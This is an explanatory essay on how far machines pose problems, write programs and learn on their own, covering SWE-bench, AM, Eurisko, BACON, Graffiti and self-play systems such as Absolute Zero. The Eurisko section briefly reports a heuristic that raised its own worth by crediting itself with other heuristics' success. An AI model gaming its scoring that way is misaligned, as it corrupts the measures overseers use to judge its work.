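# What counts as autonomous AI progress: machines that pose problems, write programs and learn without human designers

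## What autonomy means and which parts of the work it covers

In artificial intelligence, autonomy is the degree to which a machine does a piece of work without people directing it. The argument over whether a machine can do more than carry out a human design goes back to the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never finished.

Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, set out the sceptical view in 1843, in the notes to her translation of Luigi Menabrea's memoir on the Analytical Engine. To guard readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate one.

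Lovelace held that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided that people knew the series of operations to go through, although later writers often quote the remark as if she thought it could only repeat known results. She considered making up arbitrary laws for series and running the engine on them, which would yield numbers nobody would otherwise have thought of, but she expected little more from this than "a philosophical amusement". She therefore thought the engine could produce new answers, but that people had to supply the method and choose a question worth the trouble.

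The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the imitation game as a test of machine intelligence. Following the physicist Douglas Hartree, he argued that the machines Lovelace knew gave her no reason to credit them with originality, but that this did not rule it out for every machine. He answered the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of something they were taught. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, because he calculated hastily and guessed wrong about what they would do. He attributed the belief that machines cannot surprise us to the false assumption that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

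The argument from surprise is not very strong. A pocket calculator will surprise anyone who cannot multiply large numbers in their head, and Turing expected critics to object that the creative act lay in the person surprised. His remarks on learning machines make a stronger case. He proposed to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it, partly by rewards and punishments. The machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so Lovelace's phrase about knowing how to order it to perform would no longer apply. By 1950 he had only taught one such machine a few things, by a method he thought too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

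Today's systems support Turing on this point, since nobody wrote down the procedure a language model uses to repair a computer program. But in his plan, the experimenter still designs the child machine, educates it, and decides which version is better, a role Turing compared to natural selection.

### Six steps in one small repair

Much of the disagreement comes from treating intellectual work as a single thing. Someone has to choose a question, state it so that others could recognise an answer, build the tools, find an answer, check it, and judge whether it was worth having. The first two steps make up problem formulation. The steps overlap in practice, and researchers often discover what their question was while checking an answer to a different one. Still, engineers have found such divisions useful for deciding what to automate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated acquiring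 information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it, and treated how far to automate each step as a separate decision. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) describes a similar scheme that classifies software by how many of seven stages it automates, from setting a goal to evaluating the outcome against it.

Different people can handle different steps of the work, as they did with a small bug in Django, a free toolkit for building websites in Python. Robert Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Django checked each name against a pattern that was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The pattern ended with a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of the text but also the position just before a final line break. Grosse explained this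 and proposed ending the pattern with `\Z` instead. Another contributor, Ryan Schave, took on the ticket, a reviewer pointed out a gap in the tests, and the project adopted a change of a few characters in two lines.

That repair later became a task for testing AI. A model here is a program that has learned from data to turn an input into an output; a language model does this with text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from repairs like the one to Django. They collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 Python projects and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that altered the tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept a task only if at least one test failed on the old code and passed on the new, which left 2,294 tasks.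 The model receives the issue report and the old code, but not the tests, and has to write the change.

For the username fault, the work divides as follows.

| Step | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Grosse | Notices the fault and thinks it worth reporting |
| Stating it | Grosse | Describes the fault, its cause and a remedy |
| Building the tools | Django's developers and the engineers who run the model | Write the existing code, the test framework and the software around the model |
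| Finding an answer | The model | Writes the change, with the remedy in front of it |
| Checking it | A program, running tests that Django's contributors wrote | Reports whether every test passes |
| Judging its worth | Django's maintainers | Accepted the human repair before the task existed |

The model does one of the six steps, and in this instance the report already provides most of what that step should produce. Many other tasks leave more for the model to do. The human repairs in the benchmark change 33 lines on average, in codebases of hundreds of thousands of lines.

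The software around the model deserves attention because it is easy to overlook. A model by itself only returns an output. The harness is the software that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and runs its actions; *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds to its duties the decisions about when to validate the work and when to stop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) puts the relation as a sum, in which an agent is a model plus a harness. As for what an agent does, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as an AI that makes plans, adapts over several uncertain steps and acts on its environment, with little or no human oversight. (Programmers also use "harness" for the software that runs a benchmark, an older sense that *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) tries to disentangle from the newer one.)

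Jimenez and colleagues measured how much this kind of help can matter. When a keyword-based search program picked the files to show, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks. When they showed it the files edited in the human repair, it solved 4.8%. When they hid everything in those files except the edited lines and a little code on either side, it solved 5.9%. The model was the same each time, but they used the human solution to do more of the search for it. The percentages are out of date, since the best models had passed 80% on a screened version of the benchmark by early 2026, but the threefold difference is still a good reason to credit a score to the model and its harness together.

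### Checking an answer and judging its worth

The verifier is whatever decides that an answer is correct. It may be a program that runs code, a proof checker or a human expert. In the Django case it is a set of tests, and tests that people wrote to confirm one repair can be unreliable for checking another. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from that screened version, chosen because one of the company's models did not solve them consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests call a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct repair fails if it uses a different name. Verifiers can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a successor benchmark,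 found tasks whose tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The username fault is an example. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the task's identifying number, the model reproduced the substance of the report and the exact corrected pattern. When a model succeeds this way, the people who made the original repair deserve the credit for finding the answer, which had seemed to be the one step the machine did itself.

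Even a sound answer that passes fair tests may not be worth adopting. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had in fact accepted. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem, which the tests had missed. METR points out that the agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to criticism, and the newest model in the sample dates from 2025. The exact fraction is therefore a weak guide to current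 systems, and better prompting might well have reduced it, but the study does show that maintainers apply standards that the tests leave out.

Verifiers are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method descends from Turing's rewards and punishments. Where a verifier can supply the score, people don't have to grade the attempts themselves.

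### Why a claim of autonomy must name the step

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. It treats this as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so even a highly capable agent can be made to stop for approval at every step. This distinction is helpful, but it doesn't specify what the agent does without the user. Scales that give a whole system one grade have the same gap. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale that runs from a system that conducts a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight. A grade in the middle shows roughly how much of the work the system does, but not whether it chose the problem.

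Autonomy is even harder to define in scientific research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. A survey needs a cutoff, and this one is sensible, but it includes both a program that only suggests ideas and one that goes from an idea to a finished manuscript.

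FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Ding and colleagues count among the better-checked successes, automates only part of the work. A language model proposes programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the search has produced advances in mathematics. No person has to suggest the next candidate, but people must supply the mathematical problem and the evaluator. By contrast, a program that only generates research ideas needs someone else to test them and decide which ones matter.

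Success at answering questions carries over poorly to choosing them, because no test can show whether a question deserves attention. By contrast, a system with a reliable verifier can find an answer by generating many candidates and keeping one that passes.

No human scientist meets this standard. Scientists take problems from their supervisors, buy their instruments and rely on referees, and we still call the work theirs. Turing made much the same point in his remark about the seed planted by teaching. But we can usually say that a supervisor chose the problem without belittling the student who solved it. Similarly, a machine's share in a result may be large, even decisive, while people do other steps.

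### Three abilities proposed as tests

Posing new problems is the ability closest to Lovelace's objection. A machine that chose and stated its own questions would do the part of the work that FunSearch leaves to people, and that Lovelace thought the engine could not do. The Lovelace Test of 2001, named after her remark, requires an output that the machine's designers cannot explain. The number of problems a machine poses is weak evidence of this ability, because any computer can produce endless new sums. A test therefore has to include some judgement of whether the problems are worth solving.

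People have had a more practical reason for proposing that machines write software. People use software to automate other work, so a machine that could write it could extend its own abilities without a human designing each extension. Turing thought that a machine might soon help "in making up its own programmes", and Jimenez and colleagues presented progress on their benchmark as a step towards more autonomous models. Code is also attractive because a computer can run it to test it. It is less clear what counts as success, because the meaning of "automatic programming" has changed since the 1940s, and because a person who describes the wanted program in enough detail has already done part of the programming.

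If a system can learn from unfamiliar material, that is evidence that it does more than replay what its makers put into it. Turing meant his child machine to acquire abilities that its programmer had not written out in advance, and a present-day model that mastered a subject absent from its training data would be doing something similar. Its answers could not have come from its designers or its training text, which would rule out contamination. It is hard to establish that the material is unfamiliar, however, because the training data may include much of the public internet and few outsiders can inspect it.

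## AM, Eurisko and BACON: early programs said to find their own problems

The best-known early attempt to make a computer pose its own problems was AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford University. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, observed that scientists usually find it easier to attack a given problem than to propose a new one that is both interesting and manageable. He therefore gave the program no theorem to prove or target to reach. AM defined new mathematical concepts, looked for examples of them, and proposed conjectures that fitted the examples, but it could not prove anything.

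### How AM chose its next task

AM started with 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists, union, equality and the composition of two operations. It had no concept of number. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, called facets, for such things as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Lenat left most of these facets blank. AM worked only by filling in or checking a facet of some concept. Sometimes this created a new concept with blank facets of its own.

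Rules of thumb, or heuristics, guided AM's work. Lenat says there were 250, though his appendix lists 242. Under one rule, AM should try a more general version of a concept if it finds very few examples of it. Under another, AM can take any operation that turns one kind of thing into another and make a new concept of the inputs whose outputs are extreme in some way. Lenat called such rules compiled hindsight, gathered from mathematicians.

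A heuristic could also propose a task, which went onto a list called the agenda together with reasons for doing it. Each reason carried a rating between 0 and 1,000. AM always ran the task with the highest priority, which it calculated as follows:

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

The Rs are the ratings of the reasons, and A, F and C are the worths of the kind of action, the facet and the concept. In Lenat's worked example, four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500 give a first factor of 0.648. Worths of 100, 700 and 800 give a second factor of 630, so the priority is 408. Lenat set the worths of the actions, facets and starting concepts by hand, and he admitted that the formula was an ad hoc guess.

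Lenat tested whether AM's discoveries depended on the worth values he had assigned to its starting concepts. When he gave every concept the same worth, AM made largely the same major discoveries in the same order, though each took about three times as long. Picking at random from the top 20 tasks also slowed it by a factor of about three. The choice of starting concepts mattered more. When he removed the concept of equality, AM never reached numbers and spent its time deriving dull results about data structures.

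### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

AM reached numbers by loosening its test for equality. It found very few pairs of structures that were exactly equal, so its heuristic about scarce examples led it to try a looser relation. The test for whether two lists are equal compares their first elements, then compares the rest in the same way until the lists run out. Without the comparison of first elements, the test checks only whether both lists run out together, so the new relation means "has the same length as". AM then derived a standard form for structures of the same size by replacing every element with the same symbol. A collection of three such symbols serves as the number three, and pooling two collections is addition. AM went on to reach multiplication by several routes, and then its inverse and the notion of a divisor.

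Lenat prints a session in which AM had just defined the divisors of a number. It first found 26 examples. A heuristic about extreme outputs then led it to sort numbers by how few divisors they had. No number had zero divisors, and only the number 1 had one. AM found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors and 11 with exactly three. To look for a pattern among the 11, it picked 49 and listed the other concepts it belonged to, which were odd numbers and perfect squares. It then checked the other ten numbers. All were perfect squares, but not all were odd. AM then took the square roots of these numbers and found that every root had exactly two divisors. Its rules treated this as too regular to be a coincidence and raised the worth of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user told AM to call them primes.

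AM then examined the ways of writing a number as a product. For 12 these are 12 alone, 2 × 6, 2 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4. From this single case it generated 13 guesses, two of which held for all 26 numbers it had stored. One was that every number can be written as a product of primes. A further check suggested that each number has exactly one such product, once AM had excluded 0 and 1. This is the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes.

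AM had recorded an analogy between multiplication and addition, so it went through the same steps with sums. It guessed that every number is the sum of two primes, found exceptions such as 11, and weakened "always" to "usually". Later it collected the numbers for which the guess held, which included every even number it had tried except 0 and 2. AM excluded those two and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from a letter of 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program added a warning that the conjecture would be "cute but useless", because it had derived primes from division and one of Lenat's rules counted conjectures as promising only if they linked primes to a closely related operation.

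This counts as problem formulation, because nobody told AM to study numbers with few divisors. But Lenat was the one who recognised them as the primes. He judged about two dozen of the roughly 200 concepts that AM added to be significant, and 60 or 70 to be "real losers", such as the set of even primes. He also counted two moments of insight and about twenty times as many moments of stupid misdirection.

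Two of AM's ideas were new to Lenat. One was to study numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. He worked out a theory of them by hand, and then learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915. The other came from an experiment in which he added basic concepts of plane geometry but no new heuristics. AM produced the conjecture that any angle up to 180 degrees is, to within a degree, the sum of two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees. Lenat called this result esoteric at best. But AM also arrived at congruent and similar triangles in the experiment, which shows that its heuristics were useful beyond arithmetic.

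### The gap between the thesis and the program

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as a case study in how AI researchers report their work. They thought its performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure. Their main complaint was that the published account did not match the program. Lenat described a simple loop that takes the top task, gathers the relevant heuristics and runs them, but some of the heuristics he listed could not work inside such a loop. For instance, a few apply only after other methods have failed, which the loop as described cannot detect.

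The thesis supports part of this complaint. Lenat acknowledged that he had combined many of the heuristics into large blocks of code, so he could not easily trace what each one contributed. Canonize, the operation that produced numbers by finding standard forms, was one of the 115 starting concepts and had its own heuristics.

Lenat states that all of AM's discoveries came from unguided runs, but the task list he prints from a good run, perhaps the best one, shows AM requesting faster ways to find square roots, factor numbers and find divisors from the user. The last two lead towards the concept of primes. Faster methods did not tell AM what to investigate, so the claim that it chose its own questions still holds, but it did not work alone, at least in that run.

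In their reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown tried to explain why such simple methods had worked at all by looking at how AM represented its concepts. Lenat had already given the core of the explanation in *EURISKO* in 1983. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy had built on ideas from the foundations of mathematics. AM's basic moves were small changes to these programs, such as deleting a step or feeding the output of one into another. Because Lisp matched mathematics so closely, a small change to a useful mathematical program often gave another useful one. In the test for equality, again the clearest case, deleting one comparison leaves "same length", and deleting the other leaves "same first element". In a language where that test took 40 lines of instructions, deleting something would usually leave a program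 that did not run.

This explanation was offered after the event, but it had some experimental support. When Lenat applied the same kinds of change to heuristics, which he had written as long pieces of Lisp, the results were almost always useless and often worse than useless. If AM's success had come from a general talent for discovery, it should have carried over better. Much of the credit for AM's high rate of good ideas therefore belongs to its notation, which people had designed.

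### Eurisko and the fleet tournaments

AM got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts, because its heuristics suited sets better than the concepts it built from sets. Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 to remove this limit by treating heuristics as concepts that the program could invent and revise. He designed a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of small slots, so that a minor change would again tend to produce something meaningful. He also let Eurisko modify its own control loop, which always caused bugs. One heuristic the program created gained a high worth score by entering its own name as the creator of other successful heuristics.

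Eurisko is best known for designing fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction game. In the tournament version, players design a fleet of warships within a budget of a trillion credits, then fight one another. Lenat coded the rules into Eurisko and left it running overnight to design fleets and simulate battles. In the mornings he removed errors and unpromising heuristics, and sometimes added new heuristics. The resulting fleet consisted largely of small, slow, heavily armed ships, and it won the national championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules shortly before the 1982 tournament, and Eurisko won again with a new design. The journalist George Johnson wrote that the program had found its design principles itself, "with some help from its inventor". Lenat told Johnson that he had never played the game by hand.

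Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. Later retellings often leave this out. The split is only his impression, and measuring it would require running Eurisko on the same rules without his morning corrections. The tournament was a much better test than Lenat's taste in mathematics, since strangers set the rules and played the opposing fleets. But the game also supplied the problem, so Eurisko found a surprising answer to a question that people had already stated precisely, including how to decide who had won.

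For decades outsiders could not examine AM or Eurisko, because Lenat kept the code to himself and later said that he had no copy. After his death in 2023, a programmer searched for file names printed in Lenat's thesis and found both programs in a public archive of Stanford's old computer files. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) describes the discovery and reports that another programmer got Eurisko running with almost no changes. That programmer's repository, seveno4's *EURISKO*, gives instructions for running it in a modern version of the Lisp system Lenat used. The discovery shows that a working Eurisko existed, but to confirm the published results somebody would still have to repeat the fleet design and log every intervention. The AM files are hard to use as evidence in the dispute over the thesis, because white-flame's *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives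 circa 1977* dates them to about a year after it, so any mismatch could reflect later changes.

### BACON and the choice of variables

A similar question arises in physics with BACON, a program Pat Langley began at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s. Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow described its successive versions in their book *Scientific Discovery* (1987). BACON looks for laws in tables of numbers, and its central rules are simple. If a quantity has the same value in every row, BACON proposes that as a law. If two quantities rise together, it adds a column for their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it adds a column for their product. It then treats the new column like a measurement.

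These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit (P). The example below applies them to modern figures for three planets, with distance in multiples of the Earth's and time in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
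| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

The distance D and the period P rise together, so BACON forms their ratio, D/P. The ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. This new term rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is constant. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period. BACON recovered Boyle's law for gases, Ohm's law for electric circuits and several other laws by similar steps.

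David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter (1992) objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* that people had done the hard part before BACON started. They held that much of intelligence lies in deciding which features of a messy situation matter, and that AI researchers routinely did this themselves and gave the program the result. BACON received only two columns of data, both relevant. They pointed out that Kepler took 13 years over his work, and argued that he would hardly have needed that long if he had been given the same table and asked for a formula.

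Yulin Qin and Simon had already partly answered the critics in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990). They gave 14 people the planetary data without saying what the figures represented. Four found Kepler's law, and their recorded reasoning resembled BACON's rules. This is decent evidence that BACON models how people find a formula in a table. But it also supports the critics, because if four of 14 volunteers could repeat this step in a laboratory, it is unlikely to have been Kepler's main obstacle.

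The critics' objection is weaker for this law, because Kepler also knew early on which two quantities he wanted to relate. He was already looking for a rule connecting the planets' distances and periods in his first book, in 1596, but found the right one only in 1618. The objection has more force for his first law, that planets move in ellipses. To reach it, he had to work out the shape of an orbit from sightings of Mars taken from a moving Earth, which did not show that shape directly.

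Later versions of BACON introduced variables of their own. For Ohm's law, the program received only the names of the batteries and wires and the current for each pairing. It assigned a number to each wire and found that the current divided by this number was constant for a given battery. In effect, it had defined conductance and voltage. But somebody had still chosen to vary the batteries and wires and to record the current.

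Simon argued more broadly that finding a problem is itself a kind of problem solving, which a program could do by the same sort of search. He and Deepak Kulkarni tried to show this in 1988 with KEKADA, a program based on the biochemist Hans Krebs's discovery of how the body makes urea. KEKADA compares experimental results with its expectations and makes a surprising result its next topic. This answers the claim that no mechanism can choose a question, but people still contributed at an earlier stage, since Kulkarni and Simon supplied the knowledge of chemistry from which the expectations came. Langley later conceded that people played a large part in practice. *The Computational Support of Scientific Discovery* (2000), his review of successful cases, describes how developers and users had framed the problem, chosen the representation, prepared the data and sifted the output.

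### Graffiti's conjectures

Graffiti is a program that makes conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. The mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz developed it at the University of Houston from the mid-1980s, and other mathematicians took up its conjectures. The program stores a collection of graphs and calculates various numerical properties of each. It then proposes inequalities between these properties and discards any that fail for a stored graph.

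Most conjectures that survive such a test are true but dull. Fajtlowicz therefore added a filter he called the Dalmatian heuristic, which keeps a new bound only if, for at least one stored graph, it is tighter than every bound the program already has. When somebody refutes a conjecture, they can add the counterexample to the stored graphs so that the program does not repeat the mistake.

One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the average distance between points in a connected graph never exceeds its independence number. Distance is the number of lines on the shortest route between two points, and the independence number is the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two of them. In a row of four points joined by three lines, the average distance is about 1.67 and the independence number is 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988. Another of its conjectures was that the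 number of colours needed to give joined points different colours never exceeds the rank of the matrix that records which points are joined. Cyriel van Nuffelen had suggested the same thing in 1976. Noga Alon and Paul Seymour refuted it in 1989 with a graph that needs 32 colours and whose matrix has rank 29.

Fajtlowicz circulated the conjectures in a running list called *Written on the Wall*, and mathematicians wrote dozens of papers about them. These papers are better evidence that a program posed worthwhile problems than anything Lenat could offer for AM, because people with no stake in the program spent months on its conjectures. Refutations count too, since a false conjecture can still deserve attention. But Fajtlowicz had chosen the field, the properties to compare and the filter, and he removed conjectures that he recognised as trivial or already known. Attention is also an imperfect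 measure of a problem's worth, since it depends partly on who circulates the list.

### Testing whether a program found its own problem

By the late 1980s the excitement about AM had faded. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that the program had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed. In an online discussion that October, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. This is a little harsh on Lenat, who removed concepts, flattened the ratings and tried a new domain before finishing his thesis. But he ran those tests himself, on a program that few others could examine, and he did not try the most informative test, removing heuristics one at a time, because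 he judged that the computer time would cost too much.

The arguments over these programs set a fairly demanding standard. A convincing report would contain the code and a complete record of a typical run, including the failures and everything people typed in. It would also show how the same method performs with a different representation, since AM's success depended heavily on Lisp.

The hardest requirement to meet is novelty. Lenat wrote in a footnote that an idea should count as new only if neither the program's author nor its user knew it beforehand. An author who knows the idea may unintentionally build it into the heuristics, and a user who knows it may steer the program towards it. AM's rediscovery of prime numbers and BACON's rediscovery of Kepler's third law fail this test, even if their makers worked honestly. Graffiti's conjecture passes, because nobody knew whether it was true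 until Chung proved it. Language models that now write their own training tasks face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since their training data may already contain the questions they appear to invent.

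## How a system generates its own training tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of tasks that a model solves only some of the time. If the model always succeeds, there is nothing to correct, and if it never succeeds, no attempt earns a reward to build on. People have usually written or collected these tasks, but suitable ones get scarcer and more expensive as models improve. In self-play, the model acts as both a proposer, which makes the tasks, and a solver, which attempts them, while a verifier decides which attempts succeed.

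The term "self-play" comes from board games, where a program improves by playing against copies of itself. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program only has to supply an opponent. A proposer must also formulate the problem.

### PowerPlay and POET

In 2011, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described PowerPlay, an early general version of this approach. It searches through pairs of a new task and a change to the solver, starting with those that are shortest to describe and quickest to test. It accepts the first pair for which the old solver cannot do the new task but the changed solver can do both that task and every task accepted earlier. The solver therefore keeps learning the simplest task the search can find that it cannot yet do, and the repeated checks stop it from forgetting old ones. However, the rule does not include a check for whether a task is worth doing.

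Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber AI Labs introduced POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) in 2019. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, beginning with nearly flat ground. It periodically alters the courses at random, with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground, and keeps a new course only if the current walkers find it neither too easy nor too hard. Each course has its own walker, but POET also tries the walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better. It produced walkers for courses that the same learning method could not master when trained on them directly. But the programmers chose the body, the physics and the types of obstacle, so POET could vary only a handful of numbers.

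### Three tasks from one program

A language model can write its tasks as computer programs, which gives it far more freedom than POET had. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train models without any human-written practice problems. They started mainly from two versions of Qwen2.5, a family of language models that the Chinese company Alibaba released openly. Both have 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One is a general model, and the other, Coder, had extra training on code.

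Every task in their system consists of a program, an input and the output the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. For example, the program might double a number and add 1, so that an input of 3 gives an output of 7.

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the 3, and predicts the 7.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the 7, and looks for an input that would produce it.
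- In induction, it sees several pairs, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 11, with a short hint, and writes a program that fits them.

To make a deduction or abduction task, the proposer receives six earlier tasks, drawn at random, and instructions to write something different. It then writes a program and an input. Python runs the program and supplies the output, so the proposer does not need to solve its own task. The system discards programs that crash, use certain forbidden modules or give different results on two runs. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes ten inputs and a hint. The solver receives half of the resulting input-output pairs, and its program must also fit the hidden half. This discourages programs that only list the visible cases.

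Python checks the solver's answers too. In one abduction task, the program calculated the running totals of a list, looked for two totals that differed by a given target, and returned the earlier one. The solver had to find an input that made the program return 1. After several failures, the solver tried the list 2, −1, 1 with a target of 1. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2, and the last two differ by 1, so the program returns 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the answer counted because it gave the right output.

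### The proposer's reward

The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, or −1 if its answer doesn't follow the required format. A proposal that fails the checks also counts as badly formatted. To score a valid task, the system has the current solver attempt it eight times and calculates the share of successes, r. The proposer's reward is 0 if r is 0 or 1, and 1 − r otherwise.

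| Successes in 8 attempts | r | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say this reward favours tasks of moderate difficulty, but it is highest for a task that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts. A very hard task, however, will often end with no successes and so receive no reward. If the solver has a probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This average is highest when p is about 0.26, meaning that the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time.

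The formula depends only on how often the solver fails, so a pointless puzzle gets the same score as an equally hard instructive one. Any idea of what makes a good task has to come from the base model or from the proposer's human-written instructions. The instructions call for a program that requires "deep algorithmic reasoning", describe the exercise as an I.Q. test, and suggest elements such as trees, graphs and recursion.

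### What Absolute Zero gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. They compared these models with ones that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on curated problems, including SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero for mathematics and AceCoder for programming. The table groups some of the models by the model they were trained from. The overall score is the average of the code and mathematics scores.

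| Starting model and training | Curated problems | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, untrained | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| with SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| with Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| with Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Coder model, untrained | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| with AceCoder (rule-based reward) | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
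| with Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero's self-made tasks seem to have worked about as well as the curated tasks used to train Open-Reasoner-Zero. The paper's headline result is that the best Absolute Zero model beat Open-Reasoner-Zero by 1.8 points, but that model started from Coder, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general model. When both start from the general model, Open-Reasoner-Zero leads by 1.8 points. Absolute Zero's mathematics scores rose by 15.2 points, even though all its training tasks were about code.

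The gains depended heavily on the starting model. The Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from SimpleRL-Zoo's curated problems. This suggests that self-play partly brings out abilities that a model already learned from its original training text.

In this system, having varied tasks mattered more than learning which tasks to pose. When Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained, so that it relied on its instructions and only the solver learned, the general model's overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Training the proposer therefore accounted for 1.4 points of a gain of 7. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's instructions lowered the score more, to 43.8, and using only deduction tasks lowered it to 43.3.

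### Proofs in place of tests

Running a program in Python shows for certain what it does with one input, but a program usually needs to work for every input. Tests cover only a few cases, and a model that writes its own tests may repeat its mistakes in them. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write both solutions and tests, and treated a solution and its tests as correct if they agreed. The model's scores rose by an average of 19.63% for writing code and 17.49% for writing tests, relative to its starting scores. However, agreement is only weak evidence of correctness. If every test expects the answer "true", a program that always returns "true" will pass, so the researchers selected tests with varied answers.

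*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tests with mathematical proof. A proposer writes a specification, a formal statement of which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. A solver writes a program in the language Rust, along with any reasoning needed to prove it correct, and a tool called Verus checks the proof. If Verus accepts it, the program meets the specification for every allowed input. The program can still be wrong if the specification leaves out a requirement. For example, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy a specification that asks only for a sorted list.

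The solver attempts each specification ten times, and the system labels that specification easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the success rate. The proposer then reads twelve labelled examples, three of each kind, and writes a new specification at a requested difficulty. After each round, the system retrains the solver from its original state on the solutions that Verus has accepted. The proposer is never trained, but it adapts because its examples change as the collection grows and the solver improves.

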